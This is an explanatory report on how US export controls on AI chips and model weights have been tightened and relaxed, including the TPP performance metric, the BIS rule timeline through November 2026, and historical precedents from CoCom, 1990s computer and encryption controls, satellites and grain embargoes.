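# Relaxing export controls on AI chips and models: which restrictions are lifted, for whom and why

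## What is controlled and the ways a control can be relaxed

Export controls on artificial intelligence are legal limits on sending advanced AI chips abroad, or on giving foreigners access to the chips' computing power or to the most capable AI models. The United States has applied them to AI chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China, and has repeatedly tightened and loosened them. A relaxation is any change that makes a controlled item easier to obtain. Governments usually relax controls only for certain products, countries, buyers or uses.

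American rules carry unusual weight because Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes as by far the most widely used for AI work. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, also still cover a chip after it has left the United States, so they apply when its owner sends it to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country.

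### Why chips and models

The stated reasons for the controls are mostly military. An AI chip performs many multiplications in parallel, and these make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and applies most US export controls, revised the chip controls in October 2023. In that rule, BIS (2023) argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all of these. It added that China wants the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

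The argument about models led BIS in January 2025 to control some of them directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the misuses BIS hoped to prevent: military applications, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance. BIS never enforced the weight control and withdrew it in November 2026.

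Security arguments can also support a relaxation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind these rules, treats American leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited that passage when it tightened the chip controls in 2023. In January 2026 it loosened some of them for China, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. An official's appeal to national security is therefore little help in predicting whether a rule will be tightened or loosened.

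### Who decides

ECRA authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences to export them, and prohibit unauthorised exports. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. BIS defended this speed in 2023, writing that six months' notice of the October 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts. A relaxation can take effect just as quickly, as the January 2026 rule did on the day it was published.

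BIS issues the rules but rarely decides alone. It judges licence applications with other agencies, chiefly the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes other parts of government write the rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the controls released in November 2026 as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took that wording as a sign of a split between agencies (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The same rule lets the Secretary of Commerce bring further countries under the chip controls after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Presidents also intervene. Donald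 Trump approved sales of one Nvidia chip to China in December 2025, and BIS issued the rule the following January.

ECRA covers exports of commodities, software and technology, but lawyers dispute its limits. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule covers such remote access, which WilmerHale considers an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority.

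### How the rules reach a particular chip

An exporter works through the EAR in a roughly fixed order, starting with classification. Every controlled item has an entry on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

The controls also depend on the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups and treat the members of each group alike. Group A:5 is the most favoured, while D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries for which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips at about 45, up from about 40 before November 2026. Exporters also need a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

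The exporter then looks for a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without a licence when stated conditions hold. If none fits, it applies for a licence, which BIS considers under a review policy. A presumption of approval favours the applicant, while a presumption of denial means refusal unless there is a special reason to approve. Case-by-case review falls between the two, with officials judging each application on its merits. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the embargoed countries and a presumption of denial for China.

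A government can relax the control at any of these points, and much depends on which it picks.

### Measuring a chip

Classification turns mainly on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the 2023 rule is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers that it multiplies. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Chip makers count it as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula: 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up the TPP of each.

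TPP includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length puts the different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

TPP uses a chip's "dense" speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros in the data. Some chips can skip zeros, and their makers advertise a higher "sparse" speed as a result. Nvidia's version of this feature needs at least two zeros in every group of four values, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain.

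The Nvidia H200, the chip that Trump approved for China, shows how the calculation runs. The specifications from NVIDIA give 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) marks that figure as "With sparsity". The dense speed is half of it, 1,979. Multiplied by 8 bits, this gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, the sparse figure is 1,979 and the dense figure is about 989.5, which again gives a TPP of 15,832. The South China Morning Post reports the same number, citing Bernstein Research.

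TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 13 times the power of the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China, but it compared a sparse figure for the H200 (3,958) with a dense figure for the H20 (296). Using dense figures for both gives a ratio of about 6.7, in line with the "over six times" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, a little below one of the thresholds in the American rules, and Nvidia designed the chip to stay under it.

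Under 3A090 as BIS rewrote it in 2023, the stricter category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, so the second test catches small chips with a lot of computing power. A milder category covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they have a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Because the stricter category has two TPP thresholds, sources give different multiples for the H200. Its TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, but the Institute for Progress puts it at almost ten times the threshold, which fits only the 1,600 threshold.

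TPP does not measure memory. A chip must fetch its data, including the weights of the model it runs, from memory beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the data can travel, in gigabytes or terabytes per second, and if it is too low, the processor sits idle. This constraint has been getting tighter. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double.

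The H200 and its predecessor, the H100, show the gap in TPP as a measure. Both contain the same processor but differ in their memory, according to the Institute for Progress, so they have nearly the same TPP. Yet Nvidia reports that the H200, with 1.4 times the bandwidth and nearly double the memory capacity, ran one large language model 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Bandwidth explains only part of this speedup, because the extra capacity also let Nvidia process 32 requests at a time on the H200, compared with 8 on the H100.

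For its January 2026 rule, BIS therefore used two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is different from the speed of the links between chips, which BIS included in its first test in 2022. Nvidia slowed those links to make China-only versions of its chips, and BIS dropped that criterion in 2023.

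### Forms of relaxation

The list below runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest, judged by how much of the decision the government gives up.

1. Softer review. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS stops presuming against them, as it did in January 2026 for H200-class chips going to China.
2. A higher technical limit. BIS raises the performance figure at which a prohibition or a stricter policy begins. The January 2026 rule did this in part, by opening review to chips with a TPP of up to 21,000 while leaving the thresholds for needing a licence where they were.
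3. Approval of named buyers. In July 2026 BIS listed organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that may receive advanced chips without a licence, among them the Emirati AI company G42, for an initial 270 days, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* records.
4. A licence exception. Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in October 2023, lets exporters ship some controlled chips after notifying the bureau, with no licence application.
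5. A better country group. The same July 2026 rule moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5.
6. Removal of the control. In November 2026 BIS deleted entry 4E091, its control on model weights, a change set out in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
7. Announced non-enforcement. In May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply with it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

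The order is only approximate, because a measure's detailed terms can move it up or down. Countries in A:5 are normally exempt from the chip licence requirement. BIS kept that requirement for the UAE except for the approved organisations, so on chips the country received something closer to approval of named buyers, plus a presumption of approval for most other applications. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) pointed out that press reports describing the goods as licence-free were wrong.

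By announcing that they will not enforce a rule, officials can in practice free exporters from all of it overnight, but the rule remains law. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after such an announcement, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity throughout that time about which parts still applied. Exporters who rely on non-enforcement are relying on officials not changing their minds, so a company planning a data centre that will run for several years may well prefer a weaker relaxation that BIS has written into the regulations.

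### Permission, approval and shipment

News coverage of relaxed export controls often fails to distinguish between a rule change, an approved licence and a delivered shipment. The January 2026 rule, for example, allowed BIS to consider H200 applications on their merits but did not require it to grant any. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, an estimate that does not cover approvals or shipments.

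A licence approves particular exports to particular recipients, but its conditions can still delay shipment. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The exporter is not allowed to fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an American customer's. The buyer may also buy fewer chips than the licence allows.

Some published figures describe what could be sold under relaxed rules, not what is actually shipped. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one exportable under the 2025 rules, and that approval of the H200 would cut the gap to 3.54 times. They call this a potential gap, and the 3.54 figure would be the same even if no H200 ever reached China. TechInsights' estimate of $40–50 billion in Chinese demand likewise assumes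 unlimited supply.

Other relaxations let goods move without a licence, under a licence exception or for an approved organisation in the UAE. An analyst who counts licences will miss these shipments. Remote access separates the use of chips from their delivery, since a company can rent time on chips that never enter its country.

The table below includes two narrower measures not yet discussed. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* reports that in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules to limit China's ability to make advanced semiconductors and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the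 factories that make and package chips for other companies.

| Date | Published rule or government announcement | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS introduces controls on advanced AI chips for China | Tightening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites the chip thresholds and covers more countries | Tightening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
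| October 2023 | BIS creates the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing | Relaxation | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS extends its semiconductor controls and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List | Tightening | Kelley Drye |
| 13 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights | Tightening | Mondaq |
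| 16 January 2025 | BIS publishes due-diligence rules for chip foundries and packagers | Tightening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Relaxation | Mondaq |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 exports to China with a 25% charge | Relaxation | TechInsights |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review | Relaxation | Bureau of Industry and Security |
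| 14 July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE to country group A:5 and lists approved chip buyers | Relaxation | Mondaq |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS controls remote access through data centres and adds five countries to the chip licence requirement | Tightening | Morrison Foerster |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and removes the control on model weights | Relaxation | Holland & Knight |

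## What earlier relaxations of technology controls show

Western governments had relaxed controls on sensitive technology many times before they controlled AI chips. Four cases are well documented: the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, and the American controls on computers, encryption and communications satellites. These cases are not independent evidence, because the United States led in all of them and most of the big relaxations came within about ten years of each other, as the Soviet threat faded and American technology firms grew fast.

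### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950, was an informal group of Western governments that agreed which goods to keep from communist countries. No treaty bound its members and it had no enforcement powers, so every decision had to be unanimous. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, traces the allies' early cooperation to American aid. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion.

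CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The lists were secret, but by one estimate CoCom embargoed 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the fighting stopped, the number fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. American aid was shrinking by then, and European governments wanted more trade with the East.

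Members could also ask CoCom to waive the embargo for a single sale. The value of sales approved this way rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, most of it for computers. The United States wanted a stricter embargo than any other member did, yet it filed about half the requests, since its firms led the world in computers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment study, CoCom refused 101 requests from 1974 to 1977, none of them American. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed.

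Part of this imbalance arose because American officials had already screened their own exporters under stricter national rules. The allies were still suspicious. French officials complained that governments blocked a rival's sale until their own firms could offer the same product. But they had also seen a French firm win a contract to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, after President Carter refused in July 1978 to let the American firm Sperry-Univac make the sale. Carter reversed the refusal the following April.

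CoCom's treatment of China shows how much a relaxation can depend on diplomacy. Until 1957 the members restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union, then treated the two alike. In 1985, at American urging, they began to treat China more leniently. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how exporters could send China goods below certain technical limits, the "China Green Line", without a full CoCom review. The United States also offered easier licensing to countries outside CoCom that adopted similar controls. It granted these benefits in steps, and by the end of 1990 Switzerland and Finland had nearly all of them.

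The deepest cuts came as the Soviet alliance broke up. CoCom members cut the industrial list by a third in June 1990 and agreed in May 1991 to halve what was left, so about a third of the original controls survived. The White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), said the lists were cut because the strategic situation had changed and some of the technology had spread so widely that the lists were obsolete. The cuts freed most US computer exports at the time. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia got easier terms than the Soviet Union because they had signed agreements to stop Western technology from reaching Moscow through them. Commercial motives also played a part. The National Academies found that Europeans universally welcomed the American proposal for the 1990 cuts, and that much of Europe, especially Germany, saw the East as a potential market.

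CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates its founding to an agreement of December 1995 and counts 33 founding members, including Russia, one of the countries CoCom had existed to restrict. The new body is much looser. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that a CoCom member could block another member's sale, whereas each Wassenaar member decides for itself. Members report the licences they refuse, but any member may still make a sale that another has just refused.

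### Computers in the 1990s

American controls on powerful computers are the closest precedent for the chip rules, because they were also based on a performance threshold. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for anything above 195 MTOPS. Ten years later the limit for China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, about 974 times as high. *Export Controls* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002.

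The microprocessor changed the market for the computers under export control. Early supercomputers were rare, and American firms made almost all of them. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers could build powerful machines from mass-produced processors and sell them through dealers worldwide.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, examined what could still be controlled. It argued that export controls on computers make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control practical.

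Goodman and colleagues turned these premises into a range for the limit. The bottom was the level below which no realistic effort could stop computers from spreading, given their size, price, sales channels and the number sold. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. The top was the level needed for the least demanding military uses above the bottom. They found one group of uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, mostly research and weapons design, and another at about 10,000, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

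By their own forecast, the market would overtake both groups within five years. Once the market overtakes a military use, their method no longer protects that use and moves up to the next one. If there is no next one, the case for the control is gone. They advised the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, they needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). For tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, they needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could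 buy almost nothing.

The relaxation greatly reduced licensing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an earlier review with the same main title, reports that the Commerce Department approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, exporters sent 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Whether a sale needed a licence now depended on the buyer, and exporters were responsible for checking who the buyer was. Officials and companies told GAO that exporters often lacked the information to tell a civilian buyer in China from a military one.

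Some computers reached the wrong buyers. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 of them illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. American officials traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it in November 1997. Congress responded with a law that made exporters give notice of any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, gave officials ten days to object, and required a check on every such computer after delivery. Commerce was already putting the law into effect in February 1998, and the Cox Committee, a House inquiry into technology transfers to China, published its report in May 1999. The law therefore could not have been partly a response to the committee, as McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it.

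GAO sharply criticised the reasoning behind the 1996 limits. It found that the Stanford study had offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and had not examined what China or Russia could do with them, although the government had asked for this. The government had not done a threat assessment either. The Energy Department finished one in June 1998, two and a half years after the relaxation, and concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme most.

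The two sides also disagreed about availability. In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced that the 1995 forecast had come true and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely on sale. Four months later GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy such computers from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Both statements can be true, because the bureau counted every computer on the world market, including American ones sold second-hand or by mail order, while GAO counted only what foreign competitors would sell if American firms did not. GAO's measure is closer to the legal test of foreign availability, and GAO found that American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Under the bureau's measure, a country that exports freely and checks little can create the availability that it then cites as a reason to relax controls further.

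The limits kept rising regardless. The table shows those for tier 3.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | GAO |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | GAO |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | GAO |

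The early increases in the limits look reasonable in hindsight. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 civilian limit would have applied to many ordinary office machines. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer still thought the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

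The last increase is much harder to defend. The administration justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the ten in 2002, only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and Commerce had not checked it with its own study. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the practical limits of control, not military uses, had determined the number. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs, but that figure does not show how much the increase from 85,000 added. The law required the administration to provide that analysis, and it never did.

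The United States also relaxed its controls without its partners. Other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which gave American exporters an advantage over Japanese and European ones. The partners caught up within a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the limit on the Wassenaar list rose to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002.

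### Encryption

Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption products as munitions, and the State Department licensed their export. The controls were meant to protect signals intelligence, since American agencies could read foreign messages more easily if the encryption was weak. The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of its key, and companies could then easily export products with keys of up to about 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key.

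By the mid-1990s, banks, hospitals and online shops needed strong encryption for ordinary business. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) advised the government to relax export controls on encryption progressively without abolishing them. Its committee accepted that the controls had worked reasonably well on hardware, but software was harder to stop at a border, and it expected strong encryption to spread whatever the United States did. The controls could also let foreign competitors take over the market, and they were leading American companies to weaken the products they sold at home so that they could sell the same ones abroad.

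The committee proposed making products that used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard easy to export if companies gave the government their technical specifications in confidence. It recommended keeping some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt, and conceded that relaxation would probably make their work harder in the short run.

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and, in effect, offered companies access to foreign markets in return for a way to read encrypted messages. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that lets an authorised third party retrieve the key to a coded message. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with encryption of any strength after one review.

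In September 1998, before the two years had run out, the United States dropped its requirement for key-recovery plans, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). A rule issued that December freed 56-bit encryption products for export worldwide. It also let banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries buy products of 128 bits or more, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). In 1999, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) opened exports of any strength, after a technical review, to private buyers everywhere except seven states that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Exports to foreign governments remained more restricted.

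Officials presented all of these relaxations as a balance between commerce, privacy, law enforcement and national security, as in the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). According to the trade publication CIOL's account, the administration gave up a control it was about to lose anyway. A federal court had ruled the restrictions unconstitutional in May 1999, Congress was working on bills to loosen them, and the Democrats wanted the technology industry's support in the 2000 election.

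The United States has never restored the old limits. Outsiders cannot judge how much the relaxation hindered the intelligence agencies, because the evidence is secret.

### Communications satellites

The satellite controls went through a full reversal. American manufacturers wanted to launch commercial communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and sending a satellite to China for launch counts as an export. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved these satellites from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control, arguing that they had become ordinary commercial products.

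The scandal came from two failed Chinese launches, in 1995 and early 1996, which destroyed satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral. Both companies helped to investigate the failures, and critics alleged that their advice could also improve Chinese missiles. These allegations led the House of Representatives to create the Cox Committee in 1998, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, which then widened its inquiry to computers. Without waiting for the findings, Congress passed a law in October 1998 that returned the satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, two months before the committee published its report. But the companies had investigated the failures before the 1996 transfer took effect, so the scandal was poor evidence about the relaxation that Congress reversed.

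American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell in the following decade, though estimates of the fall vary with the years and the measure chosen. The industry blamed the munitions rules, which covered components as well as whole satellites. Foreign manufacturers that used American parts needed American permission for their sales, so the European company Thales Alenia Space marketed a satellite that it described as free of American parts. Others blamed the slump in satellite orders after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, or stronger European competitors whose rise had begun before 1999. Because the crash came so soon after the new rules, market shares alone cannot show which explanation is right.

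In January 2013, Congress restored the president's power to transfer control of satellite exports, and most satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014. The change eased exports to allies and other friendly buyers, but exports to China, including for launch, remained prohibited.

### What recurs

In the computer and encryption cases, and in the CoCom cuts of 1990 and 1991, officials argued that products exceeding the limits were already on the market. They were often right, but they usually relied on sellers' claims, and the Itanium episode shows the risk of not checking those claims.

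Allies normally gained access first. Tier 1 countries could buy any computer from 1996, while the limit for China did not reach 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) until 2002. The former Soviet satellites got better terms by promising to protect the technology. The clear exception was China in 1985, a communist state that gained access because its relations with the United States had improved.

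Scandals led to some tightening in three of the four cases, but governments seldom lowered a technical limit, and only satellite makers lost their relaxation entirely. After Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, CoCom's members worked on common enforcement standards. After the computer diversions, Congress added requirements for notices and inspections, but the administration announced higher limits two months after the Cox report.

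Export controls take a long time to remove once Congress has written them into law. Satellite makers waited 15 years for relief. In January 2001 President Clinton said he wanted to end the computer controls altogether, but the notification law required him to keep them. The same law also required inspections, but more than 700 were outstanding in January 2002 because the Chinese government decided when American officials could visit.

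### Where the analogy with AI chips is weak

The computer limits failed mainly because ordinary office machines became fast enough to exceed them. AI chips face less of this pressure. Nvidia's fastest gaming cards have crossed the 4,800 TPP threshold of 2023, but the chips in dispute are expensive data-centre products that come from a handful of designers and are ordered by the thousand. Officials have a better chance of tracking them than they had with desktop computers, so the history of the personal computer does not show that AI chips are already uncontrollable.

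Linking many small machines together matters more now than it did in 2002. GAO argued then that home-made clusters were unreliable and laborious to run, and a Defense Department analysis agreed that they did not match a single powerful computer. Developers now routinely train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so a limit on each chip's performance only loosely limits a buyer's total computing power unless officials also limit the number sold.

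The 1999 relaxation of encryption controls is a better guide to controls on AI models than to controls on chips. The National Research Council mainly argued that software and knowledge cross borders easily, while controls on hardware had been fairly effective. Model weights are software in this sense, but chips are factory-made hardware, so the encryption case provides little evidence about whether chip controls must fail.

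Far more money is also at stake now than in 2001. That year the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and its data suggested that losing those sales would hardly affect American manufacturers. TechInsights estimates that Chinese demand for the H200 alone could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Refusing such sales costs an exporter far more and gives the buyer's government a much stronger reason to fund a domestic substitute.

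CoCom made its deepest cuts to export controls because the Soviet bloc was collapsing. No similar collapse preceded the relaxation for China in January 2026. CoCom members could also veto each other's sales, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement gives the United States no such power over other chip-supplying countries today.

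## How chips differ from grain, oil and other bulk commodities

Governments have restricted and freed trade in ordinary goods for far longer than they have controlled computer exports, and economists have measured the results better. But grain and oil differ from AI chips in ways that change the effects of relaxing export controls.

### How governments have opened trade

In January 1860 Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier Treaty, which cut or ended tariffs on the main goods each sold to the other: French wine, brandy and silk, and British coal, iron and manufactures. Each also promised the other most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning any better terms it later gave a third country. Britain negotiated eight treaties with this clause in the 1860s and other European states copied them, so trade grew freer across the continent until the late 1870s.

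The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 extended the most-favoured-nation clause to many countries, but its members repeatedly cut tariffs on industrial goods while leaving out most farm products and textiles. Rich countries kept quotas on clothing from poorer ones until 2005, and GATT members did not agree on serious limits to farm protection until the 1990s. Rich countries opened markets in which their firms exported successfully, such as machinery, and protected those in which their producers feared imports.

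The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 followed the same pattern. Its 29 original participants, many of them successful electronics exporters, agreed to end tariffs on a list of products. The list includes semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and computers, according to *Information Technology*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative. The agreement now has 82 participants, which account for about 97 per cent of world trade in these goods, according to the World Trade Organization's *Information Technology Agreement*. In 2015 more than 50 countries added 201 products. Until then, some newer semiconductors had faced tariffs of up to 25 per cent, according to the US International Trade Administration.

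Trade in the products the agreement first covered rose from $1.2 trillion in 1996 to $4.0 trillion in 2008, according to the think tank ITIF (2016). The internet and mobile phones were also spreading in those years, so the agreement can explain only part of that growth.

These deals mostly lowered import barriers, and lifting an export restriction benefits different groups. A tariff raises prices at home, so removing it helps domestic buyers and hurts domestic producers. An export restriction keeps goods at home and lowers their price there, so removing it does the opposite. The 1860 treaty did include one promise about exports: neither government would ban or tax exports of coal, which steam warships burned.

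Participants in the Information Technology Agreement extend their tariff cuts to every member of the World Trade Organization, as Snead of the law firm King & Spalding explains. But a government can relax security controls for chosen countries without having to do the same for others. China joined the agreement in 2003 and admits many chips tariff-free, while the United States decides which of its chips can be exported there.

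### Three American restrictions on commodities

The United States banned soybean exports in June 1973 to hold down prices at home. A poor anchovy catch off Peru had made animal feed scarce, and buyers had turned to soybeans. At the time, American farmers grew about 70 per cent of the world's soybeans and Japan relied on them for about 90 per cent of its supply, according to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025). The Nixon administration ended the ban by 1 October, once it was clear that the harvest would be large.

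Japan had received no warning and began to look for other suppliers. From 1974 it helped fund soybean farming in the Cerrado, a Brazilian region that most people had thought too poor for large-scale agriculture. Brazil's soybean area grew from 19 million acres in 1977 to a record 117 million. Brazil has exported more soybeans than the United States since 2013, and in 2024 it exported 3.8 billion bushels, compared with 1.8 billion from the United States.

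The embargo probably sped up the growth of a competitor, Brazil, that had the land and the research to grow anyway. An agricultural economist told CNN (2019) that the embargo in effect created the Brazilian soybean industry, which nearly tripled its output over the next decade, but this overstates its role. *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* ranks the embargo fifth in a list of causes, after the work of Brazilian scientists who bred soybeans suited to the tropics, and explains that much of the early growth came in Brazil's temperate south, where farmers switched from other crops. Colussi and colleagues note that the Japanese programme had little effect on production in the 1970s.

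President Carter embargoed grain sales in January 1980 to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, so this case is closer to the chip controls. Exporters could still deliver the 8 million tonnes a year that the United States had promised under a long-term agreement, but the embargo blocked another 17 million. The table compares Soviet grain imports in the year to September 1980 with what American analysts had expected before the embargo, using figures from the CIA's *USSR* (1981).

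| Supplier | Expected (million tonnes) | Actual (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Others | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 |

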